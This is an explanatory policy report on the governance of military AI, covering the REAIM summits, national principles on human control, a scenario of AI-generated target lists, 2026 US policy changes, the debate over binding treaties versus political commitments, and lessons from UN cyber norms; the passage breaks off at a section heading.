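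Delegates considered measures ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but did not reach consensus on any of them. Russia's representative firmly opposed all binding measures. Russian opposition also weakened the November outcome of the autonomous weapons talks, according to the Associated Press. India's ambassador told the meeting that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. The guiding principles that experts adopted in Geneva in 2019 contain almost the same words. States can repeat that sentence without giving up any system they want, which may be why India said it in Geneva but stayed off the A Coruña list.

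Most participants did agree that further consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, suggested that states use the following months to work out next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. It is unclear what the First Committee decided about these steps. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was launching another initiative on military AI in October.

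### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

China's objections cannot explain the drop in endorsements since Seoul, because more than 60 states endorsed the Seoul text without China. Its reasons for refusing are also uncertain. The foreign ministry's account of the A Coruña summit, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, doesn't explain the decision. It reports that the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons that "always remain under human control" and urged countries to support the UN in "playing its due role". Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, wrote that China refused because the text was vague and would entrench Western dominance, and because China needed freedom to catch up. Vagueness is an unlikely reason, since China supported the Call to Action, which was vaguer still. The need to catch up is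 more plausible. However, Jin's article is commentary in a party newspaper, not a government statement.

American policy changed between the Seoul and A Coruña summits. The Biden administration endorsed the first two texts, and the Trump administration refused to endorse the third, consistent with its votes at the UN. The refusal directly removes only one country from the list of endorsers, but the indirect effect could be larger. Delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over a possible US annexation of Greenland.

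The Spanish list gives this explanation some support. The five EU members missing from it are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All but Slovakia border Russia and depend heavily on American protection, so they had reason to avoid a text that Washington had refused. But Finland, Norway, Romania and Ukraine signed, as did Denmark, the country most directly involved in the Greenland dispute. Transatlantic tension may have kept a few governments from signing, but it evidently did not determine how America's allies behaved as a group.

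The content of the text probably mattered too. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would be safer if all showed restraint but fears being the only one to do so. Governments have some reason for this fear even though the text hardly restrains anyone. If a ministry endorses a recommendation to test and certify its systems and then rushes one into service, its parliament and critics can quote the recommendation against it.

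Summit fatigue is harder to assess. Spain had postponed the meeting from September 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost momentum in the meantime. But 85 governments still sent delegations, so any fatigue was probably with signing documents rather than attending summits.

Some observers think that governments now prefer the UN. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both processes and regard them as complementary. Other governments may not share the sponsors' view. A foreign ministry with few specialists could reasonably vote for the UN resolution and ignore the summit text. At least 122 of the 167 states that voted for resolution 80/58 are not on the Spanish list, but many of them may never have attended a REAIM summit, so the gap does not show that the UN process drew signatures away.

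UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that REAIM was at "an inflection point" and that its future work had to fit with the growing UN processes. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think that the June exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to develop norms together will make this difficult. The A Coruña text makes a request to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but the meeting ended without any sign of a host for 2027. RSIS suggests that a fourth summit, if a government offers to hold one, should work on practical safeguards instead of producing another outcome document.

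## Where do national principles for military AI agree, and where do they part?

Most of the vocabulary in the summit texts and the Political Declaration comes from documents that defence ministries wrote for their own forces. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, after 15 months of consultation with industry, universities and government, according to *Ethics for an Automated Army*. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted six in 2021. Five follow the American ones, often phrase by phrase, and the sixth is lawfulness. Britain's defence ministry published five in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. China's position paper of December 2021 makes recommendations to all governments, while the Western lists are instructions for a ministry's or an alliance's own staff.

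The American wording in the table comes from the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and, for shutdown, from AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 | China, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Not one of the five; existing law applies | National and international law | Not one of the five; a separate commitment | New weapons comply with the law of armed conflict |
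| Human responsibility | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Appropriate judgment and care; clear human responsibility | Accountability for outcomes; defined means of human control | Humans are ultimately responsible |
| Reliability | Testing within defined uses, throughout a system's life | The same, with certification | Systems are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure | Safe, reliable and controllable technology |
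| Traceability | Staff understand the technology; methods are auditable | Systems are understandable and open to review | Relevant people understand systems and their outputs | No separate principle |
| Bias | Deliberate steps against unintended bias | Proactive steps, including for data sets | Proactive steps against bias and harm | No separate principle |
| Shutdown | Ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | Deactivation is one possible step | Part of human control | Humans can suspend operation at any time |

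Governments agree most closely on reliability, because every armed force wants equipment that works. They differ more over which other principles to include. In 2019 France's armed forces minister, Florence Parly, named three principles, none of them about engineering: respect for international law, sufficient human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. India's 2024 framework for evaluating military AI focuses more on engineering. Its five headings are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. They do not include human control, although Indian diplomats speak about human accountability in Geneva. Russia accepts human control in general but insists that each state choose what form it takes. In Japan's 2025 guidelines for defence equipment, the principles affect which weapons can be developed. The ministry sorts AI-equipped weapons by risk and will not develop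 one that a review finds to be lethal and fully autonomous.

Two governments may use the same word but mean different things by it. ANSI (2019), the American standards institute, described a draft of the Pentagon principles that made people responsible for the "outcomes" of military AI as well as for its development, deployment and use. The adopted version leaves out "outcomes", but the British principle includes it. If well-tested software mistakes a school for a barracks and the strike goes ahead, showing that everyone followed the procedure would not be enough to satisfy the British principle, though an American officer could try to argue that it satisfies the American one.

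China's list also contains a principle about rivalry that has no Western counterpart. At A Coruña, the Chinese delegation urged states to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage", according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official account. This is hard to reconcile with Chinese military writing. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes analysts who want AI to help China's forces overtake America's.

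### Forty targets in two minutes

Suppose software gives a commander a list of forty buildings, ranked by how likely each is to house an enemy headquarters. The commander scrolls through the list for two minutes, or three seconds a building, and approves all forty. Crewed aircraft then bomb them. This attack involves a decision-support system but no autonomous weapon.

The best-known American rule on human judgment, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, probably doesn't cover the list, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2020 principles do apply, since they cover all of the Pentagon's AI, but they also use the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the original directive nor its 2023 revision makes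 clear what level is appropriate or who determines it.

The commander's lawyers could argue that officers exercised most of the judgment earlier, when they tested the software, measured its errors, set the threshold for inclusion and excluded hospitals. A quick final check might be defensible if they did all that. But if the software arrived last month and nobody knows how often it is wrong, a three-second check is not judgment in any useful sense. The American phrase allows both readings, so the answer depends on records that outsiders will not see.

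Whether the strikes meet a requirement for "human control" depends on whose version applies. The commander can authorise the strikes and recall the aircraft, but probably cannot explain why the seventeenth building is on the list. The British principles are therefore the hardest for this commander to meet, because they require the relevant people to understand a system's outputs. China's formula requires human control of "relevant weapon systems", and the strikes meet it because the aircraft have pilots.

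The law of armed conflict may decide the case regardless of a ministry's principles, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, makes a similar point about Australia's partners, whose three policy formulas are based on the same law.

The example is plausible. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied using the system as a list of approved targets and said analysts had to check each target independently. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) says that American forces used AI more extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, where Maven helped to identify targets, than in any earlier conflict.

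More time would help, but it would not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same conclusion, and Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make such decisions in close combat, with AI that flags contradictions in the evidence. The story supports the use of AI to flag contradictions better than it supports leaving the decision to a person, since human judgment did not prevent the error, although somebody did immediately accept responsibility for it.

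One remedy would be to change what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that connects sensors, target selection and strikes as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring the commander's list under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for defining the existing categories more precisely, because officials and commentators routinely confuse them. CSIS's proposal fits this case better, since more precise definitions of autonomous weapons would still leave out software that only advises.

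### China's unacceptable weapon

In papers for the Geneva talks, most fully in 2022, Chinese diplomats described the autonomous weapon that they consider unacceptable. It has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- Humans do not intervene or exercise control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
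- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban is usually read as covering only weapons that meet all five criteria. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so China and other states would give up very little by accepting the ban. The same papers accept highly autonomous weapons if they comply with the law and people can suspend them.

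The definition leaves out almost every system that worries other governments. The strike drone with the jammed radio link, for example, is lethal and autonomous, and nobody can stop it during the jamming. But it attacks only the kinds of vehicle in its program and does not learn, so the five-part test does not class it as unacceptable. It does seem to break the principle in China's 2021 paper that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China thus recommends more restraint than it has proposed to make compulsory.

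On 11 March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Taken literally, his statement is much broader than the five-part definition. But the 2021 paper had already asked states to keep "relevant" weapon systems under human control, and the delegation at A Coruña had repeated the phrase a month before Jiang spoke. Nobody has explained which systems are relevant. The occasion also matters, because Jiang was answering a question about American military AI and used the answer to criticise Washington.

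Jiang also objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". That objection could apply to the forty buildings, which the rest of the Chinese formula does not cover, but only if China said how much influence is excessive. China has reason not to, because Yuan reports that its military is stepping up its own work on decision-support systems and on target selection at sea, in the air and in space.

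### American policy in 2026

American policy changed more than Chinese policy did. Pete Hegseth, who leads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). The six-page memo does not mention the five principles of 2020, but it has a section on what "Responsible AI" means.

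In that section the old words acquire new meanings. The 2020 principle on bias dealt with unintended errors, such as a medical system that performs worse for some patients. Hegseth's concern is "ideological 'tuning'" that stops a model from giving objectively truthful answers. Lawfulness changes too. For NATO it is a minimum that every use must meet. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers cannot impose limits stricter than the law. (This led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.)

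Hegseth's list of "blockers" to remove includes test and evaluation, certification and contracting, but not ethics. Defense One (2026) went slightly beyond the text when it reported that the strategy counted responsible AI and ethics among them. Still, including test and evaluation is enough to weaken the reliability principle. Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for each use, and accepts that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09 is in one.

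Hegseth has not publicly repealed the principles. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* now carries an archive notice that some of its information may be outdated, but the notice does not change policy. Hegseth's order to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy matters more, so the principles presumably still apply where they do not cause delays.

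The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, brought back some of the older language. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, orders standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is looser than the ability to deactivate it. It does not define traceability. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which troops depend.

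Trump's memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Negotiators had dropped a similar clause from the Political Declaration. Congress had put a similar statement of policy into a defence act in December 2024, and a president cannot repeal an act by memorandum.

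Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how a directive revised so quickly would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without any public report of a new directive.

Congress may define the disputed phrase first. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's defence bill would require human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. An investigator could use these records to find out why a particular building was on the target list. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had still not settled the matter on 22 October, when the Center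 for American Progress urged it to include strong safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

### A norm in the making, or words that bind nobody

On an optimistic reading, these lists are an early stage of a norm. Governments with little else in common say that people remain responsible and that weapons should stay under control, and they criticize each other for falling short of this standard. Jiang accused the United States of eroding accountability in war, which makes sense only if both countries are supposed to care about accountability. The language has also been useful inside the United States, where the senators who wanted to restrain Hegseth could take the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's own directive and try to make it law.

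Sceptics can point to the same events. The United States reversed much of its policy in 2026 without having to renounce any principle, and China could endorse human control while expanding its targeting software. Wording that fits opposite policies does not constrain a state's choice between them, and agreement on it may even hide the dispute.

The sceptics are right about "appropriate" and "relevant", but they are less persuasive about testing, where the principles have had some effect. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a Pentagon team that used guidelines based on the principles to examine software for reading X-rays. The team realised that the software could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, so they tested it on rare classes of image. Although this is only one medical project, and its developers had no reason to resist, it shows that the principles changed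 what engineers did.

They also modestly changed weapons policy. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the department revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 partly to include its AI policies. But the revision does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Horowitz acknowledged at the time, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever stopped or altered a weapon. When a reporter asked, the Pentagon would not comment on any specific system, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

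NATO set up a review board to turn its six principles into a certification standard. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies assess themselves, and member states can choose whether to use the board's tools. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 kept the principles unchanged and called for a network of test centres across the alliance, which would make the principle of reliability more concrete if members funded it. Britain went further in November 2024 with a directive, JSP 936, that makes its principles mandatory within the defence ministry and requires each main defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI. In Australia, The Cove offers draft procedures for units because the official doctrine process has not yet released any.

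A ministry's spending and contracts are probably better evidence of its priorities than its principles are. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed funding of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill, however, would give that office the job of checking autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. There seems to be no public case of a supplier losing a Pentagon contract because its AI was not traceable.

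## Should limits on military AI be binding law or political commitments?

A defence minister can reinterpret a predecessor's principles, as Hegseth did in January 2026. A treaty would make this harder. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 governments want one on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. No comparable campaign exists for other military AI, so the dispute over legal form is mostly about autonomous weapons, though many of the arguments would apply equally to software that picks targets for a human commander.

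### The Geneva talks after November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, most recently in 2003. In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the experts could work for years without settling whether the text would be legally binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was good enough to start negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

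On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN committee for negotiations on "an instrument", a word that does not commit them to a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chairs the CCW committee, proposed 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

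At the Review Conference in November, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions on the wording of the mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes how the drafts changed on the last night. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. The resulting mandate runs to 2028 and does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations.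 A diplomat from a pro-treaty country told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Many lawyers call a text hard law if it binds states and soft law if it does not. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a definition with three dimensions by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Obligation is the degree to which a text legally binds states. Precision is how exactly it specifies what they must do. Delegation is the authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules. The hardest law is strong in all three, and weakness in any of them makes an agreement softer.

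The table applies these dimensions to the main military AI texts and to two older agreements, the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | None in law, but endorsers undertake to implement it | Low: most measures depend on the word "appropriate" | None |
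| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | None | Fairly high, on one narrow point | None |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | None: states invite each other to follow it | Mixed: vague on human judgement, clearer on legal reviews and audit trails | None |
| Geneva instrument, due by 2028 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Montreux Document, 2008 | No new duties | High: more than 70 good practices | None at first |
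| Landmine convention, 1997 | Binding | High: a complete ban, with deadlines for destroying stocks and clearing land | Low: annual reports, and fact-finding missions if members vote for them |

How precise a rule is may matter as much as whether it is legally binding, the question campaigners concentrate on. If the Geneva group produced a protocol requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment", the phrase most governments accepted in 2025, a government could defend almost any weapon as appropriate to its context. Shaffer and Pollack class such an agreement as soft, even though it formally binds its parties, because it leaves them almost complete discretion.

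A precise and binding rule may not change anything either. If states turned China's five-part ban into a treaty, they could probably all comply without changing their plans. Shaffer and Pollack distinguish compliance, which means only that conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means the rule caused the conduct. Both sides in this debate tend to count signatures and compliance because effectiveness is much harder to show.

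### The case for political commitments

Defenders of political commitments argue that governments can agree on them quickly, adopt them without ratification, revise them as technology changes, and use them to bring in states that would refuse a treaty.

Political commitments are not always faster to negotiate than treaties. American diplomats turned their February 2023 text into a declaration with 32 endorsers in less than nine months. But Canada and its partners took only 14 months from launching the landmine treaty process in October 1996 to signing, while Switzerland and the Red Cross spent more than two years on the non-binding Montreux Document. The landmine negotiators were fast because they left the CCW, which requires consensus, and proceeded without the United States, Russia and China. Defenders of soft law can fairly reply that an agreement that must include those powers will be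 reached faster if it is non-binding, but it may still be slow. In Geneva, the majority had already given up its demand for a treaty when Russia rejected the two o'clock draft, and under the new mandate any party could block voluntary guidelines too.

The claim that political commitments are easier to revise is stronger. Shaffer and Pollack note that hard law suits fixed conditions and is difficult to change when frequent change is essential. Rules for AI do need frequent change. The REAIM governments produced three texts in three years, each more detailed than the last. Treaties can also allow for revision. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its lists of chemicals by a simplified procedure, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after the attack in Salisbury. But that convention has a standing organisation to administer it, and adding a chemical to a list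 is easier than redefining human control. The Political Declaration's endorsers can refine their measures whenever they like, but they have apparently not changed any since 2023.

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so one who wants restraint soon may reasonably prefer a political commitment. Nonbinding limits can work. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, cite SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles and bombers that never entered into force but whose limits both sides observed for years. However, both governments wanted those limits and could count each other's missile silos by satellite. Because the agreement was not in force, Ronald Reagan could end American adherence in 1986 without formally withdrawing. Ratification is slow partly because legislators have to debate a treaty and often pass laws to carry it out. According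 to Shaffer and Pollack, such laws make a promise more credible because people inside the country can use them against their own government.

The most important argument for political commitments is that they bring in reluctant states. China, Russia and the United States have all endorsed the UN's voluntary norms for cyberspace, though they may not follow them. The evidence is weaker for military AI, since none of the three endorsed the A Coruña text. Governments often reject a text if they dislike its content, even when it is not binding.

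The Montreux Document is a better example for defenders of political commitments. In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square, Baghdad. A year later, 17 states, including China, Iraq, the United Kingdom and the United States, agreed on the document, which restated existing law and listed good practices for countries that hire private military and security companies, are home to them or have them operating on their territory. Companies then drew up a code of conduct, and in 2013 governments, companies and campaigners set up an association to monitor them. Switzerland later required Swiss security companies working abroad to adopt the code. The document has no legal force, but it led to a monitoring body and, in at least one country, to binding law.

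The Montreux Document did much less about companies whose governments stayed out. Russia did not join, and the Russian Wagner Group went on to fight in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries. The document also asked governments to supervise contractors, whose misconduct embarrasses them, whereas most commitments on military AI would restrain a government's own forces. Its lesson applies best to companies that supply military AI. A defence ministry could write testing and audit requirements into its AI contracts, as the A Coruña text recommends, and companies would have to meet them to sell to the ministry.

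### The case for binding law

Supporters of a treaty argue that binding law outlasts governments, creates legal consequences, stigmatises a weapon more clearly, and influences even states that don't join. The landmine convention is a good test of these claims because its members made it without the major military powers. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that 122 countries signed the convention on 3 and 4 December 1997. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, the convention inspired the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. None of China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States has joined either convention.

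For more than two decades, no state left the landmine convention, despite many changes of government. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition convention in March 2025. These withdrawals suggest that states are more likely to leave a treaty when threatened by a neighbour that never joined than when their governments change. A treaty on military AI would have the same weakness if Russia stayed out.

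Supporters of binding law can answer that these states had to leave openly. The landmine convention requires a departing member to explain its reasons and wait six months, which gives its neighbours warning. Other endorsers of the Political Declaration can only guess whether the United States still considers itself committed to it. The convention also prevents a withdrawal from taking effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine instead declared a suspension until the fighting ends, Global Rift reports. The UN, the Canadian government and specialists in international law reply that members have no right to suspend the treaty, but they cannot make Ukraine comply.

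The legal consequences of a binding treaty arise mainly in national courts. Members of the landmine convention must provide criminal penalties for violations, so a court could imprison an officer who lays a mine. Failing to meet the Political Declaration's measure on testing carries no such risk. Sceptics are right that no international court routinely enforces arms treaties, and prosecutors would struggle with a vague offence. It is much easier to prove that an officer laid a mine than that a commander exercised slightly less than "appropriate" judgment. This is a reason to prefer narrow prohibitions, such as the one the Red Cross recommends on autonomous weapons that target people, over a general duty of human control.

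There is some evidence that the stigma created by a treaty restrains states that never join it, but it is more mixed than campaigners suggest. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet it hardly used them in the following two decades. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016. But Congress had halted exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so public revulsion may explain as much as the law does. The restraint was also reversible. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that total to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

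Mine clearance has held up better. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports 163 square kilometres of land cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025. The convention helps by setting deadlines and giving donors something to fund. But this is the part of its record least relevant to AI, because software leaves nothing in the ground to clear.

### Does soft law lead to treaties or replace them?

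Soft law can prepare the way for a treaty or fill in the details of one. Shaffer and Pollack add that states use it against hard law they dislike, especially when powerful states disagree and several forums deal with the same subject. Military AI meets both conditions. American and Russian diplomats in Geneva offered voluntary guidelines as a substitute for a protocol, so campaigners had reason to be suspicious.

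It is harder to show that existing soft law has weakened support for a treaty. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count halfway through the November conference, three years after the Political Declaration appeared. The consensus rule let Russia block treaty negotiations without needing an alternative text.

The Montreux Document offers somewhat better evidence that political commitments can displace treaties. After it appeared, a UN group of experts proposed a binding convention on private military companies, and Western governments opposed it. In 2017 states gave a new UN working group a mandate that left the legal form open, much like the mandate for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Montreux gave governments an easy argument against a treaty, though they might well have resisted one anyway.

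There are also signs that non-binding work can lead toward binding law. The Geneva experts began with general principles in 2019, and years of non-binding drafting have since produced a text that more than 70 states are willing to use as a basis for negotiations. Those states could take the text to another forum. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, as the landmine campaigners did after CCW members agreed to only modest restrictions on mines in 1996.

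A binding treaty would probably begin without the United States, Russia or Israel, and perhaps without some of Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine convention and are also not listed among the states that endorsed the non-binding A Coruña text. These governments seem to care less about legal form than about what Russia and the United States do. The treaty's supporters could still ban a narrow class of weapon among themselves, make its use a crime and refuse to buy it. They would gain little by including test methods and staff training in the same treaty, because engineers will have to keep revising both.

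## What does the record of cyber norms suggest for military AI?

Governments have more experience with political commitments on cyber operations than on any other use of software. Russia first raised the subject at the UN in 1998, and in 2015 China, Russia and the United States accepted the same list of voluntary norms.

Cyber operations are a closer precedent for military AI than landmines or private security companies. A program that scans a network for weaknesses is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who wants to repair them. Governments hide their best tools, partly because a tool loses much of its value once the other side has studied it. Inspectors cannot count these tools the way they count missiles, because anyone can easily copy them. The UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) described similar difficulties with information and communications technologies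 (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. ICTs are dual-use, any device can be the source or target of an attack, and attackers can easily conceal themselves, which complicates attribution, the work of identifying them.

### From expert groups to a permanent body

The UN began its work on cyber norms with small groups of government experts who decided by consensus. The group that started work in 2004 could not agree on a report, according to UNODA's *Information Security Fact Sheet*. In 2010 its successor recommended a dialogue on norms. In 2013 experts from 15 countries agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to how states use information and communications technologies. Experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council accepted this, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Takes a Big Step Forward on Cybersecurity*.

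Two years later, experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms in the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). States should:

- cooperate to make ICTs more stable and secure;
- consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution;
- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- help each other against criminal and terrorist uses;
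- respect human rights online;
- not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- secure supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities, and share remedies;
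- not harm other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

Only three of these norms, on territory, critical infrastructure and emergency teams, are prohibitions. Most of the others are requests for work that a prudent government would want to do anyway. In December 2015 the General Assembly unanimously called on all UN members to follow the report, according to UNIDIR.

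The next group, with experts from 25 countries, broke down in June 2017 over a draft report that mentioned self-defence, the law of armed conflict and, indirectly, countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) explains that the 2015 group had avoided the same dispute through careful wording. For example, the 2015 group listed principles such as distinction and proportionality without naming the law they come from. Cuba objected in 2017 that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace would legitimise war there. The objection is weak, because that law limits how states fight whether or not they were entitled to start.

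The Cipher Brief gives a more practical reason for the resistance, which is that Russia and China feared the United States would use the text to justify retaliation. Chinese officials also said privately that they were reluctant to commit themselves while they trailed the United States in cyber capabilities. Jin Liang's commentary on China's refusal to sign the A Coruña text made a similar argument about AI. The American negotiator, Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position*, accused the opponents of believing that their states could act in cyberspace without limits. The report required consensus, so disagreement over part of the text was enough to stop all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) reports one account in which the experts had agreed on about 95 per cent of the text before Cuba blocked it, and another in which the failure was inevitable.

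In 2018 the General Assembly approved two parallel processes, a Russian-backed working group open to all states and an American-backed group of 25 experts. The two groups could have produced rival sets of rules, but both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The experts described their report as adding "a layer of understanding" to earlier ones. They also finally named the law of armed conflict. To answer objections like Cuba's, they noted that this law applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles does not legitimise conflict.

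A second working group, which finished on 11 July 2025, agreed on a permanent UN mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, considers this agreement a major outcome. The mechanism will hold annual plenaries and a review conference every five years.

The UN Global Mechanism's first results are mostly procedural. At the July 2026 plenary, states adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 by consensus. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), the chair also confirmed the leaders of two thematic groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on building states' capacities. Both groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that states had blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any one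 state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from a Russian information security association, shows that Russia still wants legally binding agreements. Other states think the existing norms are sufficient and want to put them into practice. EU Cyber Direct observes that with a permanent body, diplomats no longer have to negotiate over its successor, but they also lose the deadline that used to push them to agree. A permanent forum on military AI, which Vestner and Cleobury think possible, would have the same trade-off.

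### A directory of people to call

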